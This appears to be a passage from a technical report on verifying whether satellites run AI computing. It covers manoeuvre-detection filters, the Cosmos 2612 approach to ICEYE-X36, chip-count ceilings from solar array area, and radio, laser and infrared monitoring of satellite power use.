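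A value far above 1 suggests a manoeuvre. Zhou and colleagues note that this test is easy to do but depends heavily on the quality of the earlier orbit and the noise in the measurement. When the prediction is old or poor, the expected error is so large that a real manoeuvre falls within it.

Analysts can also calculate the smallest amount of thrust that would join the old orbit to the new one, or train software to recognise manoeuvres in tracking data. In 2023 LeoLabs applied machine learning to its radar data on two Russian satellites and detected a small burn by one of them, Resurs-P3, that was probably part of its disposal. Zhou and colleagues caution that there are few real, labelled manoeuvres on which to train such software, and that its decisions are hard to interpret.

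### Filters that switch between coasting and manoeuvring

A tracking filter updates its estimate of an orbit with every new measurement. An interacting multiple model (IMM) filter runs two models at once, one that assumes the satellite is coasting and one that allows for much larger unexplained changes. After each measurement, the filter raises the probability of the model that better predicted that measurement. It flags a manoeuvre when the second model's probability passes 50 per cent.

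The designer also has to choose how readily the filter switches from coasting to manoeuvring, balancing missed small burns against false alarms. Some filters adjust this setting from their own results, but *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (Han, Choi and Kong, 2026) identifies a flaw in doing this with an IMM filter, which blends its two estimates at every step. After a small burn, the blending moves the coasting estimate towards the manoeuvring one and shrinks the mismatch that should reveal the burn. The paper's design, RD-IMM, measures the mismatch with a separate coasting filter kept out of the blending.

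In the simulated test, four telescopes orbiting at 622 km observed a geostationary satellite every minute, and the satellite made one burn. Each entry comes from 50 runs.

| Size of burn | Burn along the path: detected, median delay | Burn out of the orbital plane: detected, median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 12%, 210 minutes | 36%, 103 minutes |
| 1 m/s | 80%, 107 minutes | 98%, 42 minutes |
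| 3 m/s | 100%, 9 minutes | 98%, 9 minutes |
| 10 m/s | 100%, 4 minutes | 100%, 4 minutes |

A standard IMM filter with a fixed setting detected only 6 per cent of the 1 m/s burns, which was lower than its false alarm rate. RD-IMM raised a false alarm in 3.2 per cent of 500 runs without a burn. That is below the 5 per cent limit Han and colleagues set for the separate filter, but each run covered only about six hours. At the same rate, an operator tracking one satellite continuously would get a false alarm about every eight days, and one tracking 1,000 would get about 125 a day. RD-IMM also detected fewer burns when observations were less frequent. It detected 52 per cent of the 1 m/s burns along the path with an observation every 15 minutes, compared with 80 per cent with one every minute.

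Ground telescopes can detect much smaller manoeuvres, but much more slowly. According to Han and colleagues, existing methods detect geostationary manoeuvres of a few centimetres per second from ground observations, but only at the next track, which may come hours or days later. The delay makes these small burns detectable because the satellite's displacement grows with time. A geostationary satellite that changes its speed by 3 cm/s along its path has shifted by about 100 m after an hour, but by 7.8 km after a day, or 45 arcseconds as seen from the ground.

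Mao, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations*, tested another method using real flight data from burns by two European satellites, Sentinel-3A and Sentinel-6A. They simulated the telescope observations and assumed that the orbit before each burn was known perfectly. For Sentinel-6A, which fired along its path, three later tracks were enough to estimate the delta-v correctly at 5.17 m/s. For Sentinel-3A, which fired sideways, the estimates ranged from 2.25 to 2.29 m/s, against a true value of 2.40. The burn time was harder to estimate. With two tracks, the estimate for Sentinel-3A was more than 13 hours too early. It fell within the burn only with five tracks, the last taken 37 hours after the burn.

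### Cosmos 2612 approaches ICEYE-X36

In October 2026 a Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2612, flew close to ICEYE-X36, a radar-imaging satellite that belongs to the American arm of ICEYE, a company founded in Finland. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) explains that ICEYE openly gives Ukraine's armed forces access to satellite images. The Space Force published both satellites' orbits, so Buitrago Montenegro could reconstruct the encounter from public data alone.

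The data were 1,408 element sets from April to October, minus 54 duplicates, which gave three to four a day for each satellite. Buitrago Montenegro measured their accuracy over periods without manoeuvres, much as Jankovic had. The 95th-percentile error in relative position was 0.44 km for predictions six hours ahead, 1.28 km for a day ahead and 38 km for a week ahead.

Cosmos 2612 had started preparing five months earlier:

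| Dates in 2026 | Change of orbit | Minimum delta-v |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 May | Tilt changed by 0.89° to match ICEYE-X36 | 117.4 m/s |
| 30 September | Orbit raised by 47 km | 25.5 m/s |
| 7 October | Tilt adjusted by 0.03° | 4.0 m/s |
| 10–12 October | Orbit lowered by 48 km to match ICEYE-X36 | 26.8 m/s |
| 15–21 October | Approach and retreat | 5.7 m/s |

The total change in velocity is between 174 and 180 m/s, depending on whether burns in opposite directions are added together or cancel out. About two thirds of it was used to match the orbital tilt in May. Analysts noticed the manoeuvres at the time. RUSI's *Checkmate?* reports that four Russian satellites from an April launch moved into ICEYE-X36's orbital plane in late May.

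After the climb on 30 September, ICEYE-X36 gained on the higher, slower Cosmos 2612 and passed it every six and a half days, at a distance of about 54 km. Cosmos 2612 then came down to the same altitude, some 450 km behind. On 15 October it dropped another 2.4 km, which made it circle faster and catch up. It stayed within 5 km of ICEYE-X36 for 41.4 hours, from the afternoon of 16 October to the morning of 18 October, and within 1 km for the last 14.6 hours. At the closest point, their relative speed was only 0.08 m/s. Cosmos 2612 then climbed 2.5 km above ICEYE-X36 and by 20 October had fallen about 480 km behind.

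LeoLabs reported the approach while it was happening. Novelly (2026), in *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent*, quotes the company as saying the satellites were about three miles (4.8 km) apart on the afternoon of 16 October, down from more than 200 miles a day earlier. These distances agree well with the public element sets, although they come from the company's own tracking.

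### Testing whether the approach was natural

Two satellites in similar orbits can drift together by chance, so Buitrago Montenegro formally tested that explanation. The test started from the satellites' orbits at seven times, from 0.75 to 10.35 days before the closest approach, and predicted their motion from each, assuming no manoeuvres. It rejected natural motion as the explanation if the predicted relative position was wrong by more than three times the 95th-percentile error. This was a strict standard, since none of 5,087 comparisons from quiet periods had exceeded 2.25 times that error.

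The two latest starting points passed, as they should have, because the satellites were already close by then. All five earlier ones failed, with discrepancies of 16 to 195 times the expected error. Predictions from about three and five days before the encounter put the satellites some 340 km apart when they were actually less than a kilometre apart.

To find out which satellite was responsible, Buitrago Montenegro removed each satellite's manoeuvres in turn. The predictions that had failed were still wrong by 29 to 367 times the expected error when Cosmos 2612's manoeuvres were removed, but by no more than 1.2 times when ICEYE-X36's were. The study concluded that ICEYE-X36 was responsible, and this held for all 18 combinations of thresholds tried.

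Buitrago Montenegro discloses one weakness in the attribution, which is that two of the test's rules were changed after the first result was known. Under the original rules, the test showed that manoeuvres were necessary but could not assign them to either satellite, partly because the detector had also flagged tiny changes in ICEYE-X36's orbit that were probably noise. Still, the contrast of 29 against 1.2 is so large that it is hard to think of a reasonable rule that would give a different answer.

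### How close did they come?

The published distances differ by a factor of almost 40:

- The public element sets give a separation of 39 m at 06:33 UTC on 18 October. The error is about 0.75 km, so Buitrago Montenegro concludes only that the distance was below 0.79 km, with 95 per cent confidence.
- LeoLabs told CNN that the satellites were about 500 m apart during part of the encounter, and warned that repeated manoeuvres made the figure uncertain.
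- Vantor photographed both satellites from orbit and estimated a distance of 1.02 km, which Novelly (2026) published in *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite*. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) cautions that the picture may not show the closest moment.
- The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) gives 26 m, citing the tracking website Orbital Radar.

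The first three figures are compatible, since they describe different moments and have different errors. The 26 m figure is probably a prediction that never came true. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* gives the time as 16:07 UTC on 19 October, and its share message describes the satellites as "predicted to pass" at that distance. By then Cosmos 2612 had been retreating for more than a day. A prediction based on an element set from before the retreat would have shown the satellites staying close together.

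Commercial radar data can reveal much finer movements. According to *'Whatever Russia is testing, it's sophisticated'*, the company COMSPOC used LeoLabs data to find that two other Russian satellites, Cosmos 2581 and 2583, were about 3 m apart and that Cosmos 2583 made several small burns to hold its position. The 3 m separation is smaller than the 24 m accuracy LeoLabs gives for its orbits, but it is still plausible because a radar that observes two neighbouring objects in one pass makes many of the same errors for both, and these cancel when analysts subtract one position from the other.

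### Consent and purpose

Public data could not settle whether the operation was cooperative, because a visit that ICEYE had agreed to would have produced the same orbits. ICEYE-X36's failure to move away could mean that ICEYE accepted the approach or was unaware of it, or that the satellite lacked propellant. *Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite* (David, 2026) reports that the Dutch satellite observer Marco Langbroek called the approach "completely non-consensual", and Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* also describes it as nonconsensual. An ICEYE US spokesperson said the company was aware of the situation and "tracking it closely", which is not how an operator would normally describe a visit it had arranged.

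The purpose is even less certain. The US government accused the satellite of "threatening behavior" and weapons operations (Wilkins, 2026, *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"*). Langbroek worried that Russia might be preparing an attack. An expert quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) thought Russia was demonstrating its military prowess, and LeoLabs called the intent uncertain. Inspecting a satellite, eavesdropping on it and rehearsing an attack can all begin with the same approach.

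Outside analysts could repeat this analysis from public element sets only because the Space Force published the orbits of both satellites. It withholds the orbits of hundreds of others.

### Burns that cancel out between observations

Analysts can miss large manoeuvres when observations are sparse, as the last line of the delta-v table shows. Between 15 and 21 October, Cosmos 2612 used at least 5.7 m/s to approach ICEYE-X36, stay beside it and leave. Yet the difference between its orbits at the start and end of that week corresponds to only 0.03 m/s. If sensors had tracked it only once before the approach and once after the retreat, the two orbits would have looked almost identical in size and tilt, and only its position along the orbit could have suggested that it had manoeuvred.

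Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only one burn between tracks. If a satellite makes several burns, many combinations of size and timing can lead to the same final orbit. Analysts usually prefer the combination that needs the least propellant, since operators try to save it, but an owner trying to hide something has a reason to manoeuvre less efficiently.

### Continuous low thrust

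Many satellites now have electric thrusters, which push very gently for long periods. Methods that assume an instantaneous burn become less accurate as the burn gets longer. Mao and colleagues calculated that, for a thrust acceleration of 0.001 m/s² along the path, this assumption causes an average position error over the next day of 4 m for a 5-minute burn and 2.5 km for a 40-minute burn. When they artificially lengthened Sentinel-6A's burn to 30 minutes, the instantaneous model failed completely. Their own model, which also estimates when the burn starts and ends, gave a delta-v within 0.1 per cent of the true value.

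Mao and colleagues limited their search by assuming that a single burn rarely lasts more than an hour, because satellites run short of electrical power. That assumption would be unsafe for the reference platform, which has ample power. An electric thruster that turns half its power into thrust, with an exhaust speed of 20 km/s, needs about 2 kW to produce 0.1 N. The platform could supply that from just over 1 per cent of its peak power and thrust for weeks while its processors kept working.

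On a 2-tonne platform, a thrust of 0.1 newtons adds up to 4.3 m/s a day and raises the orbit by about 8 km a day. Public element sets would reveal the climb quickly, even without a sudden jump. Thrust that only cancels drag is harder to detect. With its array nearly edge-on to the air, the platform would sink by at most about 80 m a day at the air density assumed earlier, and a thrust of 0.001 newtons would hold it up. Analysts would then have to notice that the platform was not sinking as it should. A more automated process might fit the same data with a drag term close to zero and report no manoeuvre. Han and colleagues leave low thrust and long gaps between observations to future work.

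### SJ-21 and the dead satellite

A satellite without working thrusters can also change orbit if another spacecraft tows it. In January 2022 China's Shijian-21 (SJ-21) docked with a dead BeiDou navigation satellite in the geostationary belt, towed it to a disposal orbit several hundred kilometres higher and released it. Commercial telescopes followed much of the operation, but SJ-21 left its usual position during daylight, when most of them could not observe it.

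Raising a geostationary orbit by 300 km takes a velocity change of only about 11 m/s. An analyst who looked only at the BeiDou satellite's element sets might have concluded that its owner had revived it. While the satellite and the tug were docked, a ground telescope would have recorded a single point of light, so analysts needed the history of both objects to work out what had happened. The same ambiguity could arise with a computing platform that a separate tug delivered or moved.

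### Losing custody and getting it back

A manoeuvre can make operators lose custody of a satellite, as happened with the two GPS satellites in 2025. Cosmos 2612 caused smaller problems of the same kind. An element set from early on 16 October implied that Cosmos 2612 would overtake ICEYE-X36 and get about 100 km ahead, but the next set, more than nine hours later, placed it about 3 km behind.

Continuous thrust makes the prediction fail faster, because the shift grows with the square of time:

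shift ≈ 1.5 × acceleration × time²

A thrust of a tenth of a newton along its path would put the reference platform 35 km from its predicted position after six hours and 560 km after a day, by which time it would be running more than a minute early or late. A narrow radar beam pointed using a day-old orbit would miss it.

Operators would still know roughly where to search, because the platform would stay in nearly the same orbital plane. They could search that plane, as amateur observers do, or rely on a radar fence to detect the platform again. To confirm that it is the same object after a short burn, analysts can project the old orbit forwards in time and the new one backwards. The two paths should meet at the time of the burn, within the margin of error, because the burn changes the satellite's velocity but not its position at that instant. After a long burn the paths may not meet exactly,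 so Mao and colleagues widen the tolerance.

Turning the platform's orbital plane directly by one degree would take about 132 m/s, or at least a month of continuous thrust at this level. The owner could use less propellant by climbing 50 km, which takes 27 m/s, and letting the Earth's bulge turn the plane at a slightly different rate. Cosmos 2612 apparently did this, as Cosmos 2499 had. But the plane would take about 40 days to shift by one degree, and radars would have many chances to detect the platform in that time.

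### What manoeuvres reveal about a computing platform

Regular corrections to an orbit, called station-keeping, are good evidence that an object is an active, controlled satellite rather than a dead one or a piece of debris. A weekly altitude correction by the reference platform might need a burn of about 0.3 m/s, which would raise the semi-major axis by nearly 600 m and be easy to find in public element sets.

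Observers could not tell from a platform's manoeuvres that it was computing. Communications and imaging satellites hold their altitude in the same way, and any satellite with thrusters may have to avoid others. Mao and colleagues cite SpaceX's report that Starlink satellites made 49,384 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2024, about 270 a day. A computing platform that did the same would look like any other satellite in a large fleet.

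Some patterns would be more suggestive. A satellite whose owner uses propellant to keep it in a dawn-dusk orbit probably needs steady power, but radar satellites need that too. Satellites that hold positions a few hundred metres apart may be exchanging data, as Google plans for Project Suncatcher, or practising military manoeuvres like Cosmos 2581 and 2583.

A lack of manoeuvres is even weaker evidence. At 80 m a day, the reference platform would sink only about 30 km in its first year, so its owner could leave the thrusters off for months and keep the processors running throughout.

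## Activity and purpose: whether a tracked satellite can be shown to be computing

Analysts who know a satellite's orbit, size and manoeuvres can still disagree about what it does. Whether the satellite is working, how much power it uses and what the power is for are separate questions. A burn, a controlled attitude or a radio signal shows that a satellite is working. Its power use is harder to measure, although analysts can work out an upper limit from a photograph of its solar array. The purpose is harder still to determine, because a processor running a language model and one running a weather forecast can draw the same electricity and give off the same heat.

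### A ceiling on the number of chips

The area of a solar array limits a satellite's power, and therefore how many processors it can run. To estimate that number, analysts have to assume how much power each chip needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a ground data centre with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip including its share of supporting equipment. The chip alone draws up to 0.7 kW.

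For the reference platform's 440 square metres, the result depends on how generous the assumptions are:

| Assumed array efficiency | Power | Assumed power per chip | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 kW | 1.2 kW | 125 |
| 35% | 210 kW | 0.7 kW | 300 |
| 100% | 599 kW | 0.7 kW | 855 |

An inspector who wants an upper limit on the number of chips should choose assumptions that allow the most chips. The middle row does this, since 35 per cent efficiency is higher than excellent solar cells achieve and 0.7 kW per chip leaves no power for memory, pumps or lasers. If the photograph understated the array's area by 10 per cent, the upper limit would rise from 300 chips to 330. The last row gives a physical limit that no real array could approach. The platform's actual average load of 120 kW would run about 100 chips at 1.2 kW each.

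The ceiling on computing is much less firm than the ceiling on the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, chips would be about 6.6 times as efficient after four years, and the same array could support enough of them to match nearly 2,000 H100s. Matching a cluster of 5,000 H100s would take 50 reference platforms carrying H100s, but only about eight carrying the newer chips. Inspectors would therefore have to revise any rule based on array area every year or two.

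A satellite's chips can be no newer than its launch, because nobody can yet replace them in orbit. Forethought assumes that about 9 per cent of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience on the ground. At that rate, a satellite launched with 100 working chips would have about 62 after five years.

### Reactors, batteries and other uses of power

For a satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, the power ceiling has to be estimated from the radiator instead of the solar array. Forethought notes that modern chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C. At that temperature, the platform's 120 square metres of radiator could shed about 200 kW. An owner could exceed this figure by using a heat pump to make the radiator hotter than the chips, but that would require extra power and machinery. If the reactor turned a quarter of its heat into electricity, producing 150 kW would leave another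 450 kW of waste heat to radiate. A photograph showing large radiators and almost no solar array would be a reason to suspect a reactor.

Batteries let a satellite briefly use more power than its array produces. In an extreme example, one version of Huber's proposed weapons inspectors draws 1,600 kW while firing its beam but averages only about 4 W, because each encounter lasts a second or less. Huber compares the batteries with the pack of a Tesla Model S Plaid, which stores 100 kWh and weighs 479 kg.

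Computing usually needs power for much longer. Running at 150 kW for an hour would take one and a half of those packs, and running for a day would take 36, with a total mass of 17 tonnes. A satellite with a 10-square-metre array, which produces 3.4 kW, would need 44 hours to recharge after an hour at 150 kW. Array area therefore limits the total computing a solar-powered satellite can do in a month, even if it does not limit the peak rate.

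A large solar array could also power equipment other than computers. Electric thrusters are easy to rule out because using 150 kW for thrust would raise the reference platform's orbit by hundreds of kilometres a day. A powerful radar or communications transmitter would need an antenna, which photographs should show, and would emit much of its power as detectable radio waves. If analysts found a 440-square-metre array but no large antenna, strong signal or sustained thrust, computing would be a good explanation. An owner could weaken this inference by fitting a large antenna and using it occasionally. The antenna would add mass, but the processors could use most of the power the rest of the time.

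### Listening for radio signals

A listener needs only an antenna and a receiver to pick up a satellite's radio signal. The signal's Doppler shift changes as the satellite passes. For a satellite at 600 km transmitting near 2,070 MHz, the received frequency falls from almost 50 kHz above the transmitted frequency to almost 50 kHz below it. The exact frequency curve depends on the orbit and the listener's location, so the listener can compare it with the curves expected from known satellites.

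Scott Tilley, a hobbyist in British Columbia, used this kind of comparison in autumn 2025 to identify signals from Starshield satellites. According to NPR's *A classified network of SpaceX satellites is emitting a mysterious signal* (2025), Tilley had accidentally started a scan of 2025–2110 MHz. Satellites normally use that band to receive commands from the ground, so no signals should have been coming down in it. Tilley recorded one for a few minutes, compared it with orbits that amateur observers had worked out with telescopes, and found that it matched Starshield.

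The satellites belong to a network that the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency, had been launching since May 2024. Tilley's paper, *Detection of Strong S-Band Emissions from the Starshield Constellation*, reports that the signals fit satellites circling the Earth 14.97 times a day in orbits tilted about 70 degrees. That rate corresponds to an altitude of about 575 km.

Brodkin (2025) reports in *US spy satellites built by SpaceX send signals in the “wrong direction”* that Tilley eventually detected signals from 171 of the 193 known Starshield satellites. Some signals were 9 MHz wide and 10 to 30 times as strong as the noise. Others were narrower and changed frequency from day to day. The signals were strong enough for fairly small ground stations to receive, but nobody had publicly reported them in the 16 months since the first launch. Rick Reaser, a spectrum consultant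 who once managed frequencies for the Defense Department, told Brodkin that people would not notice such signals unless they were looking for them.

The signals showed that most of the satellites were working, but not what they were doing. A few new satellites stayed silent while moving to their final orbits. Tilley thought this made routine control signals unlikely, since operators need those most in the early weeks. He suggested that the signals came from the satellites' working payload. NPR's other expert, Kevin Gifford of the University of Colorado Boulder, thought SpaceX might simply have been using a quiet band. Tilley found that the United Nations register describes the satellites' function only as "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications".

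Even a listener who knew a link's data rate would learn little about the amount of computing behind it. The most data that a radio channel can carry is

data rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

A channel 9 MHz wide, with a signal ten times as strong as the noise, can carry up to 31 megabits per second. If 100 chips each produced 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes per token, their combined output would be 6.4 megabits per second, about a fifth of that capacity. A few photographs could fill the same channel with almost no computing, and encryption would hide whether the satellite was sending photographs or tokens.

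### Laser links

A laser link gives an outside listener even less, because the beam is so narrow. The width of a well-focused beam is roughly

width = distance × wavelength ÷ diameter of the transmitting aperture

A 1.55-micrometre infrared laser beam sent through a 10 cm telescope is about 16 m wide at 1,000 km. A 2 GHz radio beam from a 1 m dish is about 150 km wide at the same distance. To intercept the laser, a listener would have to put a receiver almost exactly in line with the intended one.

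Links between satellites also stay far above the ground. The straight line between two satellites orbiting at 600 km and 1,000 km apart never drops below about 580 km. SpaceX's *Starmind* page describes satellites that connect to one another by laser and send AI results to Earth through Starlink. A listener on the ground would receive only Starlink's ordinary radio signals, in which the AI results would be mixed with other users' internet traffic. A reference platform built this way could run its processors continuously and transmit by radio only in emergencies.

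Forethought estimates that current commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, far too little for ordinary methods of training a frontier AI model across many satellites. Answering users' requests is much easier, because each satellite can work alone. Dozens of large platforms flying within about a kilometre of one another would give analysts some reason to suspect training. Widely separated platforms would suggest independent tasks, although training methods that require less communication could weaken that inference.

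### Accidental radio noise

Electronics also emit unintended radio noise. *Understanding the impact of satellites on radio astronomy observations* (2025) attributes this noise to sources such as internal clocks and switching power supplies. It interferes with radio astronomy, but it could help analysts because a satellite can emit it even when it communicates only by laser.

*Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites* (2024) reports that radio noise from one older satellite, Starlink-1306, measured about 167 janskys (a unit of radio brightness) at 125 MHz, but only about 3 janskys between 116 and 124 MHz. Such narrow peaks could help analysts recognise a particular type of electronics. *Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey* (2024) reports that the newer satellites leaked noise at different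 frequencies and were on average 32 times as bright as the oldest type.

Linking a signal to a function is harder. Astronomers first detected one group of Starlink emissions while the satellites were climbing to their working altitude, which made the propulsion system a possible source. The survey then detected similar emissions from satellites already at that altitude, which cast doubt on that explanation. Starlink is an openly operated fleet of thousands of nearly identical satellites, and analysts would have much less evidence about a single undeclared satellite.

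Sensitivity also varies. *Detection and characterisation of Starlink VHF TT&C emissions at 137.055 MHz* (2026) describes a search with 127 antennas at a radio observatory in Xinjiang, China. In about 42 minutes of recordings, the researchers found no convincing accidental noise from Starlink, but found an unknown signal that they later traced to its telemetry and control links. *SNIFFLES I* (2026) reports emissions at higher frequencies from Starlink V2 Mini satellites and China's Hulianwang-Digui satellites, which astronomers tracked with the Mopra radio telescope in Australia.

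A platform with 100 AI chips would contain powerful switching supplies and many fast clocks, so it might be noisy. The owner could block much of this noise with metal shielding. None of these studies compared a satellite's noise with its computing load, so analysts would not know which frequencies to look for. Their best chance would be to compare a suspect satellite with others of the same declared design and investigate any difference.

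### Heat

Even if an owner hides what a satellite's processors are calculating, the processors must give off heat, which leaves the satellite as infrared radiation. Infrared is therefore a promising way to measure power use, though the measurement is not straightforward.

The complication is that a solar array absorbs about the same amount of sunlight whether or not the satellite uses the electricity. When the processors are idle, the unused energy stays in the array and warms it. When they are busy, the energy leaves the array as electricity and comes out of the radiators as heat. The total hardly changes. For the reference platform, assume that the array absorbs 90 per cent of the sunlight and radiates from both faces at 85 per cent of the theoretical maximum:

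| | Processors idle | Processors using 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Heat leaving the array | 539 kW | 389 kW |
| Array temperature | about 63 °C | about 36 °C |
| Processor heat leaving the radiators | none | 150 kW |
| Radiator temperature | much colder | about 60 °C |

These figures leave out heat from the Earth. An infrared sensor has to measure at least two temperatures, because a single measurement of total heat would be almost the same in both columns. Catsamas, Caddy and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in *Thermal infrared characterization of spatially unresolved resident space objects* and list on-board data processing among the activities that should make solar panels cooler.

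A telescope can measure the temperatures of the array and radiators without seeing them separately. Hotter surfaces emit more of their radiation at shorter wavelengths, so astronomers can compare a satellite's brightness through several filters and calculate which mixture of temperatures fits best. In *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues estimated how well this would work with a space telescope about as large as NASA's WISE and eight filters between 3 and 20 micrometres. Detecting differences of around 100 °C, as when a thruster fires, would require a signal only 10 times the noise, which might take 10 seconds to collect. Differences of around 10 °C, typical of changes in power flow, would require a signal more than 1,000 times the noise and about five minutes.

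The reference platform's array would cool by about 26 °C under load, while its radiators would warm by much more. In geostationary orbit, a telescope like this should be able to detect the change. In low orbit, another satellite often passes too quickly for a five-minute observation, but it can come much closer. A thermal camera with a half-metre aperture could distinguish details about 2.5 m across from 100 km away, so it could measure the temperatures of the radiators and the array separately and directly.

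### Which sensors measure heat

Most tracking sensors can't make these measurements, because they rely on radar echoes or reflected sunlight. Satellites that warn of missile launches detect heat, but from rocket engines, which are far hotter than a radiator. GSSAP's inspection satellites carry infrared cameras, but little has been published about what they can measure. Caddy and colleagues conclude that tracking networks have largely neglected infrared, at least in published work.

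One obstacle is the atmosphere, which absorbs infrared at many wavelengths and glows at others. A telescope in orbit avoids this, but it has to be very cold or its own heat spoils the measurement. WISE used frozen hydrogen to cool its telescope to −265 °C. When the hydrogen ran out, the telescope warmed to −73 °C and could no longer use its two longest-wavelength filters, the ones best suited to observing satellites near room temperature.

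Researchers have nevertheless measured satellites' heat for decades, usually with instruments built for something else. Catsamas and colleagues review the main results:

- IRAS, an astronomical satellite of the 1980s, recorded about 190,000 detections of objects in orbit, but analysts matched only 2,047 of them to known objects.
- The Midcourse Space Experiment, a military satellite, found that objects in the Earth's shadow were cooler on average than those in sunlight. It could not distinguish working or dead satellites from rocket bodies by temperature.
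- A 3.6 m telescope on Maui measured ten geostationary satellites at about 40 to 200 °C. The researchers suspected that the hottest readings came from transmitters facing the Earth.
- The same telescope observed one satellite both in service and after its owner had retired it. The retired satellite was cooler, at about −13 to 40 °C.

The last result is the most relevant because it shows that heat can help determine whether a satellite is working. But the retired satellite was also tumbling, so its changing orientation may have contributed to the difference.

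Caddy and colleagues compared a remote temperature measurement with readings from a satellite's own thermometers. They searched WISE's old images and matched more than 300 streaks to known satellites and rocket bodies near geostationary orbit. The operator of one of these satellites gave them temperature records from the time of the observation, when the satellite was in a cold part of its daily cycle and its heater had just come on. WISE's measurement agreed with the operator's record within the margin of error, so the researchers could tell that the satellite still had power.

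This was a single test at one moment. WISE's calibration was too uncertain for the researchers to measure the two temperatures needed to estimate processor load. The published comparison also does not show the actual temperatures, to protect the operator. The test supports the basic method, but nobody has yet used infrared to show publicly that a satellite's computers were busy.

Ground telescopes would at least receive plenty of infrared from the reference platform. *On the Impact of Satellite Constellations on Astronomical Observations with ESO telescopes* (2020) estimates that a satellite near 27 °C and 2,000 km away could give up to 100 janskys at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, whether or not it was sunlit. A surface of little more than a square metre would emit that much. The platform's radiators would be more than 100 times as bright if they faced the telescope.

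A satellite's heat can also be detected at millimetre wavelengths, between infrared and ordinary radio. *Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites* (Foster, Chokshi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first such detections, made with the South Pole Telescope. The paper's formula gives about 88 janskys for a 440-square-metre array facing the telescope from 1,000 km away, nearly 3,000 times the noise in one second of data from a single detector. Measuring a satellite's power use this way would be much harder than detecting it, because brightness at these wavelengths is proportional to absolute temperature. Cooling the array from 63 to 36 °C would dim it by only 8 per cent, and a slight change in viewing angle could have the same effect.

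### From power use to purpose

A series of infrared measurements could give a clue to a satellite's purpose as well as its power use. A radar satellite uses more power when it is imaging, and a communications satellite usually carries more traffic over populated areas. A computing platform in nearly constant sunlight could run at the same load throughout its orbit. If analysts found a steady load of 150 kW with no matching radio transmission, computing would be the most likely explanation.

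The owner could defeat the test by using electric heaters to keep the load constant when the processors were idle, or by scheduling computing to imitate another kind of satellite. For example, a platform could compute hardest over cities to pass as a communications satellite. Even without a disguise, an observer could not tell from the heat whether a satellite was running AI or other computing, or whether an AI model was permitted or forbidden.

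### Computing inside a large constellation

The hardest satellite to expose would be one that everyone can track, in a fleet with a plausible public purpose. Forethought suggests that an ordinary communications satellite, such as an enhanced Starlink V3, could carry a few kilowatts of computing. It might run AI models, store popular files or filter data before sending them to the ground. These are normal functions, so the processors alone would not be suspicious.

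If an owner added two H100s to each of 7,852 satellites, the number of Starlink satellites in Huber's study, the fleet would have about 15,700 chips, three times as many as one of Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip clusters. Each satellite would need an extra 2.4 kW, or about 7 square metres of array. If its array already covered 100 square metres, the addition would enlarge it by 7 per cent, which is within the 5 to 10 per cent error of an area measurement from good photographs. If the satellites had spare power, the owner might not have to enlarge the arrays.

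The extra heat would be equally hard to notice. Skinner, Russell and colleagues (2018) found that geostationary satellites built on the same basic design have similar infrared signatures, so analysts can estimate one satellite's signature by observing others. This could expose a few modified satellites in a fleet, but it would fail if the owner modified all of them, because analysts would have no ordinary ones to compare them with.

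A fleet with chips spread this thinly could answer many separate requests using models small enough to run on two chips, but training a large model over ordinary laser links would be very slow. The reference platform's 100 chips could do far more as a group, but its much larger array would stand out in most constellations, though not in a declared fleet of AI satellites like Starmind. The owner of such a fleet could conceal forbidden work just by running different software.

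### What weapons inspection offers as a model

Huber's study of nuclear weapons in orbit describes how a constellation could be inspected satellite by satellite. In the main design, an inspector satellite moves into the same orbit as its target and stays within 1.76 km of it for about six minutes. It fires a beam of high-energy photons, which would split some of the heavy atoms in a warhead, and counts the neutrons that come out. Huber calculates that 69 inspectors could check all 7,852 satellites in five years, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a warhead in any satellite that carried one.

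Checking a random tenth would take about 17 inspectors. If f is the fraction of satellites inspected, κ is the chance that an inspection detects what it is looking for, and D is the number of satellites with something to hide, the chance of catching the owner is approximately

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − κ × f)ᴰ

For five warheads this is 1 − 0.91⁵, the 37 per cent that Huber reports. Huber argues that a risk this large may deter a government from cheating.

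The sampling calculation also applies to computing, with a more favourable result, because one computing satellite, unlike one warhead, usually doesn't matter. An owner wanting 5,000 H100s would need about 50 reference platforms. If inspectors could recognise each one with the same 90 per cent reliability, checking a random tenth of the fleet would catch the owner 99 per cent of the time. If the owner spread the chips across all 7,852 satellites, inspecting two would probably be enough.

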